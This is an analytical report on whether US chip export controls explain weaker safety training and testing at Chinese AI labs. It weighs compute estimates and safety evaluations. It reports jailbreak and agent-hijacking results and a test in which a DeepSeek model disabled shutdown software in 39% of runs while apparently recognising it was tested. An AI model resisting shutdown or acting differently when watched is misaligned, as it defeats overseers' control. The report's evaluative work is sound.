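# Compute scarcity under export controls as a constraint on Chinese AI safety training and evaluation

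## The safety shortfall and three explanations for it

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to supply China with the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls are meant to limit the compute, or computing power, that Chinese developers have for building, testing and running AI models. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered large-scale remote access to such chips. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the 2022 controls and the launch of ChatGPT as two shocks that hit Chinese developers within weeks of each other.

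Chinese developers publish less safety testing than the leading American companies, and several of their models refuse harmful requests less reliably. The usual explanations are a lack of know-how and weak incentives. A third, the compute explanation, is that labs short of chips use the compute they have to make models more capable, and cut safety training and testing first. If that is right, US export controls, which Washington defends on security grounds, also make some widely used models less safe.

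Three companies come up most often. DeepSeek names its models after itself, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes the GLM models. All three release leading models as open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

### How labs build, test and serve a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict text. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word throughout trillions of words of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding, so it may well follow a question with another question.

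Post-training makes a pre-trained model usable. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A new release can now improve on its predecessor through post-training alone. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training.

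Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Developers use it to answer customers' questions, to test models, and to do reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write attempts before they can be graded. Many of the same chips can do any of these jobs, so the time a chip spends on one is unavailable for the others.

Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. In the simplest version, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, along with similar-looking harmless requests so that it does not learn to refuse everything. A model with only this training often refuses a blunt harmful request but complies when someone disguises it, a technique called jailbreaking. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers produce inputs designed to make the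 model misbehave, train it on the failures, and repeat the process. Each round requires inference to find the failures and more training to fix them.

Safety evaluations test a model for harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for capabilities that could cause serious harm, whether or not the model would normally refuse to use them. The developer can run both kinds of test before release, and outsiders can run them afterwards. Developers may also put safeguards around the model, such as a separate program that screens requests and answers. Those safeguards are not included when somebody downloads the weights, and a determined user can also remove the refusals from the downloaded model.

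### What the tests found

The starkest figures on the publication of safety results come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

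The nine companies' 857 releases average about 95 each, so the count probably includes many minor versions that few labs anywhere would write up separately. The count also leaves out American companies, so it cannot show a gap by itself. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute, does allow a comparison. It grades AI companies on their safety practices, and no Chinese company was in its top three.

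Much of the public evidence on how Chinese models behave comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to see whether hostile instructions could divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

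Those models are more than a year old. A later comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dates from July 2026 and includes DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 alongside recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its results are a good deal more mixed:

- On 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
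- On ten tasks that involved building working software exploits step by step, without an openly malicious framing, it never refused.
- On sensitive biological questions it complied less often than the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 among them, but still much more often than the American ones.
- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. Against attacks that CAISI developed for each model, it held out longer than the other open-weight models and less long than the closed American ones.

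Z.ai works under the same export controls as DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the controls alone cannot explain why GLM-5.2 is more robust than their models.

The evidence for Moonshot is thinner. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it reported on capability, censorship and adoption, but not on harmful requests. A joint assessment of the newer Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The assessment mainly covered K3's capabilities and gave no compliance rate.

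CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, and it tests Chinese models under instructions from President Trump's AI Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the 2025 results by saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Politics can also affect when results are published. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leadership hesitated.

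Some of the gap could also come from filters outside the models. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any outside filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no filters added. This fairly represents what someone who downloads the weights will get, but it compares a model plus its filters with a bare model.

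Independent tests partly settle this. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own online service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed 98 to 100% of the time under attack. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, tested Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

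Chinese testers have also found problems, so it is hard to attribute the whole shortfall to American bias. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute in Beijing, identified high risks in Chinese models, although it kept most of the results anonymous. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun found it safer than earlier V4 models in several respects. But when warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its ordinary behaviour may differ.

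There is a shortfall to explain, but 94% against 8% is no longer a good summary of it. The shortfall varies from lab to lab, and in DeepSeek's case, at least, it is more in resisting deliberate attempts to get around refusals than in refusing blunt requests.

### Know-how, incentives and compute

Perhaps the labs do not know how to make a model withstand attack. Teaching a model to refuse a direct request is now routine, but making it withstand an attacker takes people who understand how models fail, and tests good enough to show whether a fix has worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was perfect on direct requests and nearly defenceless under attack, is roughly what one would expect from a lab that had mastered only the routine part. Any gap in knowledge would be confined to this specialism, since the labs plainly do not lack general engineering skill. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming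 problems, CAISI measured V4 Pro at 74%, against 79% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

Another possible explanation is that the Chinese labs have too little incentive to work on safety. American developers face legal deadlines, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five of them published or updated fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The Chinese labs also do not seem to lose much business over weak safety. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among many models, in the week after its release.

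Chinese labs do answer to regulators. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 reviewers credited Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting with giving firms a stronger baseline of accountability than Western firms on some indicators. The state also cares a great deal about political speech. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Some of that agreement may come from the Chinese text in its training data. To the extent that Moonshot trained it in deliberately, the lab found the skill and the compute to shape a model's answers when the authorities insisted, which supports the incentives explanation.

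Incentives can also change quickly. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued in July 2026 that Beijing would face much the same pressures as Washington once Chinese models became dangerous, and cited reports that it was already considering restrictions. A few weeks later, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Judging by what Fasano and colleagues found in September, the two weeks added little protection.

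Under the compute explanation, the labs may know how to do safety work and want to do it, but they lack the chips or cannot spare them. Suppose Washington lifted the controls and DeepSeek doubled its compute. If specialist skill is the obstacle, little would change until the lab hired or trained specialists. If incentives are the obstacle, the new chips would go into a more capable model. Safety work should grow without new staff or new laws only if compute is the obstacle.

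Real cases probably involve a mix of these explanations. People learn adversarial training largely by running experiments, so a shortage of chips can lead over time to a shortage of know-how. Weak incentives matter more when compute is short, because a lab must then choose which jobs to delay. A compute shortage could explain why a lab never ran a test, but not why it withheld the results of a test it did run, since publishing them takes almost no compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the non-reporting in the SemiAnalysis count comes from tests that were run but not published.

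### The compute explanation as a chain of four claims

Spelled out, the compute explanation makes four claims:

1. Export controls reduce the compute that Chinese labs have.
2. The labs must therefore ration compute among competing uses.
3. Safety training and safety evaluation use enough compute for the rationing to matter.
4. Labs cut safety work before they cut other work.

This explanation depends on all four claims. If each is 80% likely and independent of the others, the probability that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴). Each claim can also be partly true, in which case the explanation accounts for less of the shortfall but isn't false.

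The effect of export controls on a Chinese lab's compute is the difference between what the lab would have had if it could buy chips freely and what it has now, including compute from Chinese-made chips and any other source it has found. A Chinese lab may also own fewer chips than an American one because it has less money, which would not be an effect of the controls.

Researchers at American labs also get fewer chips than they want. Rationing can therefore explain the safety shortfall at Chinese labs only if it is so much tighter there that managers turn down safety jobs their American counterparts would approve.

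The argument that compute scarcity explains the safety shortfall depends on how much compute safety work uses, and this may be where it is most likely to fail. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and spends one on safety, and export controls then cut its total to 50. Maintaining the safety work would take 2% of its compute instead of 1%. Dropping the work would free only one unit for other projects, so scarcity would be a poor reason to drop it. If safety work used 20 units, maintaining it would take 40% of the remaining compute, and the pressure to cut it would be severe.

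The claim that labs cut safety work first is partly a claim about incentives. A compute shortage forces a lab to cut something, but it does not determine what. A lab with a legal duty to test its models, or with customers who demanded testing, might cut a product experiment instead. Labs could also cut every activity by the same share, in which case Chinese models should be about as safe as American models built on a similar budget.

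## What export controls leave Chinese labs to work with

US export controls constrain some kinds of AI work more than others. Pre-training a leading model requires many thousands of closely linked chips for weeks, while a safety test can run on a small number of chips in almost any data centre. A lab could therefore be badly short of compute for training and still have enough for testing.

### From the 2022 rule to H200 sales

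The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. Its original rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, essentially an H100 with slower links, which it could legally sell to China. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

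The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS kept the licence requirement for all of China, changed the performance limits, and added a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buyer has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

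Nvidia designed the H20, its next chip for China, to fit under the 2023 limits. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but somewhat faster memory, so it is poor for training but good for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

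The H200 is a much stronger chip, and until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to sell the chip to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. BIS chose these limits so that the H200 and AMD's MI325X would qualify. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of about 15,800.

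According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions require a laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, to test samples from each batch, and the buyer to have procedures that keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States.

Throughout this period a Chinese lab could legally rent chips that it could not buy. A 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia's best chips, install them there and rent them to a lab in Beijing. By August 2026 a US agency was mapping these rentals. *US reviews China's remote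 access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the review to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had drawn attention to the loophole.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS published an interim final rule on 19 November 2026, which takes effect immediately while the public can still comment on it. The rule's legal mechanism is narrower than the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. The difference matters for a safety team looking for chips to rent.

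The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China, and it applies wherever the data centre is. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

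If an overseas data centre starts to supply significant compute to Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must then get a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and posts for social media users. This exemption helps a company like ByteDance, which runs TikTok, much more than it helps DeepSeek.

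The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The parts of the rule have different deadlines:

- **19 November 2026:** the rule took effect for new shipments and transfers.
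- **21 December 2026:** shipments that were already on their way on 19 November must be complete.
- **19 January 2027:** public comments close.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must have a licence if they want to continue.

Under the rule, an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a business that needs to buy new chips every year or two, but much less of one to an operator that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals, so operators may face trouble over contracts they believed were lawful.

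### Would a small rental for safety testing need a licence?

According to Morrison Foerster, compute is "significant" when its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score 15,800 each, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

Renting 760 H100s, just under the threshold, provides about 550,000 chip-hours a month. That is little compute for training a frontier model but a lot for testing one. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, on the slightly weaker H800, for the final training run of V3. A safety team renting 760 H100s would have that many chip-hours in about five months.

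TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental makes no difference to the threshold as Morrison Foerster describe it. Renting 2,000 H100s for an afternoon would exceed it, but renting 700 for a year would not. For most tests the limit is only an inconvenience, because a lab can run thousands of test questions in sequence instead of all at once. The inconvenience is greater when a release date is close.

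It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to compute supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate allowance for each customer. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as covering the compute a data centre provides to Chinese "companies", and advise operators to consider separating those customers from the rest. If the threshold applies to the combined total, a safety team renting only 50 chips could push its host over the limit. Compute is also added up across linked data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one large customer over several connected buildings.

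Operators may also turn away business that the rule permits. BIS expects them to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and the income from renting out 50 chips may not cover the legal fees. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. A Chinese safety team may therefore find few operators willing to rent to it. BIS wrote an explicit exemption for shopping and social media, and an equally explicit one for safety testing would remove much of the doubt.

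### Legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggling and rental

**Legal imports** now consist mainly of whatever H200s and weaker chips BIS licenses and Beijing lets in. Nvidia may ship at most one H200 to China for every two it ships to American users. This limit is unlikely to grow much, since American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips. Actual deliveries may be lower because they also depend on Beijing, which has an interest in keeping demand for Huawei's chips strong. The H200s that do arrive can be used for any kind of work, including safety training.

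**Chinese-made chips** come mostly from Huawei, which sells them under the name Ascend. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Neither figure is a count of chips delivered.

American chip-sale rules do not stop a Chinese lab from buying Huawei's Ascend chips, but US policy still affects the supply. The equipment controls make advanced chips harder to manufacture in China, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have them made elsewhere. BIS also claims some authority over the finished chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including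 specific Ascend models, risked violating US export controls and could lead to criminal penalties. A Malaysian data centre that also buys from Nvidia has to take that threat seriously, but it is hard to see how Washington would enforce it against a Chinese lab running Ascend chips in China.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that smuggling has brought more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China. That would be enough power for about a million H100s, if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server, networking and cooling.

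Part of their evidence of smuggling is public trade data, in which prices are better evidence than volumes. The servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, as expected for servers full of AI chips and far more than ordinary servers cost. That average rose sharply in 2026. China also reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, but smuggling isn't necessary to explain most of that difference. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

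Some of this trade could be legally licensed H200s, since BIS opened that route in the same year. SemiAnalysis also relies on private data that it sells to subscribers and outsiders cannot check. Even so, its estimate would have to be very wrong for the smuggled supply to be unimportant. Little is known about which companies have the chips, and a national total of 1.5 gigawatts does not mean that DeepSeek or Moonshot has many of them.

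**Rental of overseas data centres** is the route that the November rule directly targets. AIAIAI.FYI report that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 570,000 H100s for a year. Cloud contracts often run for several years, and some of the lost business may not have involved Chinese tenants, so Chinese labs have probably lost far fewer chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a squeeze on Chinese developers from both the rule and American AI companies' efforts to stop them from using American models' output.

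Some rental will continue, because operators can apply for licences and small customers can stay under the threshold. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, even though the policy is meant to keep American chips from them. They note that it is up to the government whether this remains legal.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond by training at home and running inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This could work partly because inference divides easily into small, separate jobs, which a lab could place with unconnected hosts. Open weights also help, because an American or European cloud company can download a Chinese model and serve it to its own customers without any Chinese company having to rent anything. Outside safety testers can also download and run these models, so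 the controls hardly limit their work.

### Why Ascend chips suit inference better than pre-training

Replacing one of Nvidia's current GB300 chips takes an estimated 3–5 Ascend chips for inference and 8–10 for training a frontier model.

Part of the difference is that inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read a large share of the model's weights from memory. Pre-training processes huge batches of text at once, so the chips do far more arithmetic for each weight they read, and arithmetic speed matters more.

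In September 2025, Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip, with listed memory speeds of 1.6 and 4 terabytes a second. A processor in Nvidia's GB300 reaches 8, so its memory is two to five times as fast. For eight-bit arithmetic, Huawei listed one quadrillion operations a second, compared with about five quadrillion for Nvidia's chip.

A 5 to 1 gap in arithmetic accounts for only part of the 8–10 to 1 ratio in training. The rest has to come from lower utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. In pre-training, thousands of chips each process part of the data and must combine their results before any of them can take the next step. One slow chip delays all the others, and one broken chip can force the whole run back to its last saved state. A lab that replaces each Nvidia chip with several Ascend chips has several times as many parts that can fail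 and connections that can slow the work down. These problems affect inference less because each small group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so if one group fails, the others can continue.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, hit persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference.

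Chinese chips can nevertheless train large models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained a model in its LongCat series on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips perform about as well as Ascends, it takes 8–10 of them to match one GB300 in training, so the cluster is equivalent to 5,000–6,250 GB300s for training and 10,000 to about 16,700 for inference. LongCat shows that a company with Meituan's money and engineers can pre-train on domestic chips, though doing so is expensive. We can infer little from a successful run about how many earlier attempts failed or how long it took to make the software reliable.

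The evidence on inference is more direct because the chips are already serving customers. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, the model Fangcun's researchers had tested for safety in October. It also published its code for running the model on those chips, so other companies do not have to write all of it themselves.

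### Moving safety work to domestic chips

Most safety evaluation is inference, including any grading done by another model. A lab that can serve customers using Ascend chips can therefore run evaluations on the same chips with the same software.

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes into inference, to produce the model's attempts. In adversarial training, the search for successful attacks is mostly inference too. Updating the weights afterwards requires training, but much less than pre-training does. Huawei and Zhejiang University have already used about 1,000 Ascend chips for extra safety training of DeepSeek-R1.

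A lab with both kinds of chip has a good reason to move this work to the domestic ones. Suppose an evaluation needs 100 hours on an Nvidia GB300, and one GB300 does as much work as four Ascends in inference and nine in training. Running the evaluation on the GB300 takes up 100 hours that the lab could have spent on training. Running it on Ascends takes 400 chip-hours, but those would have done only as much training as about 44 hours on the GB300. Moving the evaluation therefore reduces the lost training by more than half. If the lab doesn't trust its Ascends with training at all, running the evaluation on them displaces no training.

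This weakens the compute explanation. A shortage of the best Nvidia chips can delay a lab's next large model without preventing the lab from testing its current one. Defending the explanation would require showing that domestic chips are too difficult to use for safety work, or that the lab is already using all of them for something else.

Safety work can be harder on Huawei's Ascend chips because nearly all AI software, including most safety tools, assumes Nvidia chips and Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. Huawei has its own system, CANN, and engineers may have to rewrite parts of the code whenever a model's design changes. This hardly matters for simple question-and-answer tests once the lab serves the model on Ascend, because the test program only has to send text and read the reply. It matters more for tests that look inside the model and for automated attacks that calculate which small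 change to a prompt would weaken a refusal, because these require calculations that ordinary serving software does not perform.

Splitting reinforcement learning between Ascend and Nvidia chips can make training unstable. The chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the model that generates the attempts may not behave quite like the model that learns from them. The differences are tiny for any single token but can add up over a long answer. A lab can avoid this by running the whole process on Ascend, but those chips are less suited to the weight updates. The engineers who can solve problems like these are often also working on getting the next model out.

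Demand from paying customers is probably the bigger obstacle. The calculation above assumes that the Ascend chips would otherwise be used for training, which they do badly. If they would otherwise serve customers, which they do fairly well, using them for safety evaluation no longer has an advantage, because 400 chip-hours of testing displaces 400 chip-hours of paid work.

Customer demand for a lab's chips varies through the day. For part of 2025, DeepSeek cut its prices by half or more during the night in Beijing, which suggests it had spare capacity then. Most safety tests, unlike customers' queries, can wait for these quieter hours, so a lab that wanted to test more could often do so with little loss of sales.

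The November rule could shrink those gaps. A lab that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has to serve the customers who were using them elsewhere, most obviously on its Ascend chips at home. If foreign hosts take over those customers instead, as SemiAnalysis's forecast would suggest, the domestic chips stay free for other work. Where those customers go will probably matter more to a Chinese safety team than whether it can legally rent 760 H100s.

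## How much compute Chinese labs have

Chinese labs rarely publish how many chips they have. The public evidence consists of a few national estimates, two companies' share-listing documents, a leaked transcript from DeepSeek and many press reports about ByteDance's spending. This evidence is uneven, but it shows that Chinese labs have enormously different amounts of compute, so the shortage affects each lab differently.

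### The national stock

The most detailed national count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A chip's value in H100e is its rated speed in eight-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which allows different chips to be added together. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s come to only about 224,000 H100e, which understates their usefulness for inference.

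ChinaTalk adds up four sources of supply:

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company reports and sales estimates. For smuggling in 2025 and for overseas rental, ChinaTalk ran simulations that draw each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, thousands of times, and report the spread of results. The results are only as reliable as those ranges. After news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis's more recent figure of 1.5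 gigawatts, or about a million H100s, is more than double ChinaTalk's total for smuggling but still within its range.

The range for the national total appears to come from adding up the four low ends and, separately, the four high ends. That range is too wide if the four errors are independent, because they would rarely all fall in the same direction. The usual rule for combining independent errors gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

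More than a third of the total is rented overseas, and much of that will need a US licence after February 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use the overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. That delay seems unlikely to prevent such runs, because the chips in a Malaysian cluster mainly need to exchange data with each other, not with computers in China. One reader replied to ChinaTalk that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle.

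ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day, in which Nick Corvino worked from the demand for computing instead of the supply of chips:

1. Running all of China's AI services, from chatbots to recommendation feeds and surveillance, takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock.
2. Chips installed for inference are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for this work.
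3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. If each training chip runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, that requires another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together these come to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment, and divides by 20% to get 2.8 million.

The result depends on the 20% assumption, which Corvino bases on conversations and on the range other people use. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

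The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino intends the 20% to cover training chips that sit idle between runs, but step 3 already allows for eight idle months a year, and step 2 already allows for idle inference chips. The work in these steps uses an average of about 237,000 H100e for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's answer. The close match between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and the count of chips deserves more weight.

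The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, whereas ChinaTalk's total would be about 14%. The two figures are compatible because Epoch leaves out smuggled chips, overseas rentals, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. With the same exclusions, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.16 million H100e, just under 6% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch counts worldwide.

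Google owns about 5 million H100e, though much of that goes to cloud customers and other Google products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had access to 1 to 2.5 million at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. A single American lab may therefore have had about as much compute as all of China's AI companies combined, and the Chinese companies also need theirs to run shopping recommendations and video feeds.

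### What MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed

The best figures for individual labs come from Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to publish them when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax makes companion and video apps as well as language models. Both companies' listing documents include spending on R&D compute, which covers everything used to develop models, including experiments and failed runs, but not the cost of serving customers.

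MiniMax spent $141 million in the twelve months to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the twelve months to June 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with Epoch's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. That is about 35 times MiniMax's spending and 23 times Z.ai's.

Nearly all of this money was spent on renting chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax has no training cluster of its own and rents from Chinese and Singaporean cloud companies. Z.ai's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud companies. Z.ai also has some hardware of its own, which the $216 million excludes, so its R&D compute was somewhat larger than that figure implies.

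Denain and Wu wanted to know how much of the spending went on final training runs, the ones that produced released models. Companies usually don't publish the cost of those runs, but their size in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) can often be estimated. The cost then follows from a formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the useful arithmetic that one chip does in an hour. Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the peak for Nvidia's H800 in 16-bit arithmetic. They also assume utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour.

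A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.5 million at 25% utilization and a price of $2.25 per chip-hour. At that utilization, one chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour, so the run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours. The cost falls to $1.2 million under the most favourable assumptions (35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour) and rises to $5.6 million under the least favourable (15% and $3.00).

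Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because it includes so much inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. At 10% utilization, 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost about $6.3 million, compared with about $21 million at 3%. Cost estimates for safety training that use the formula share this uncertainty, because much of that training is reinforcement learning.

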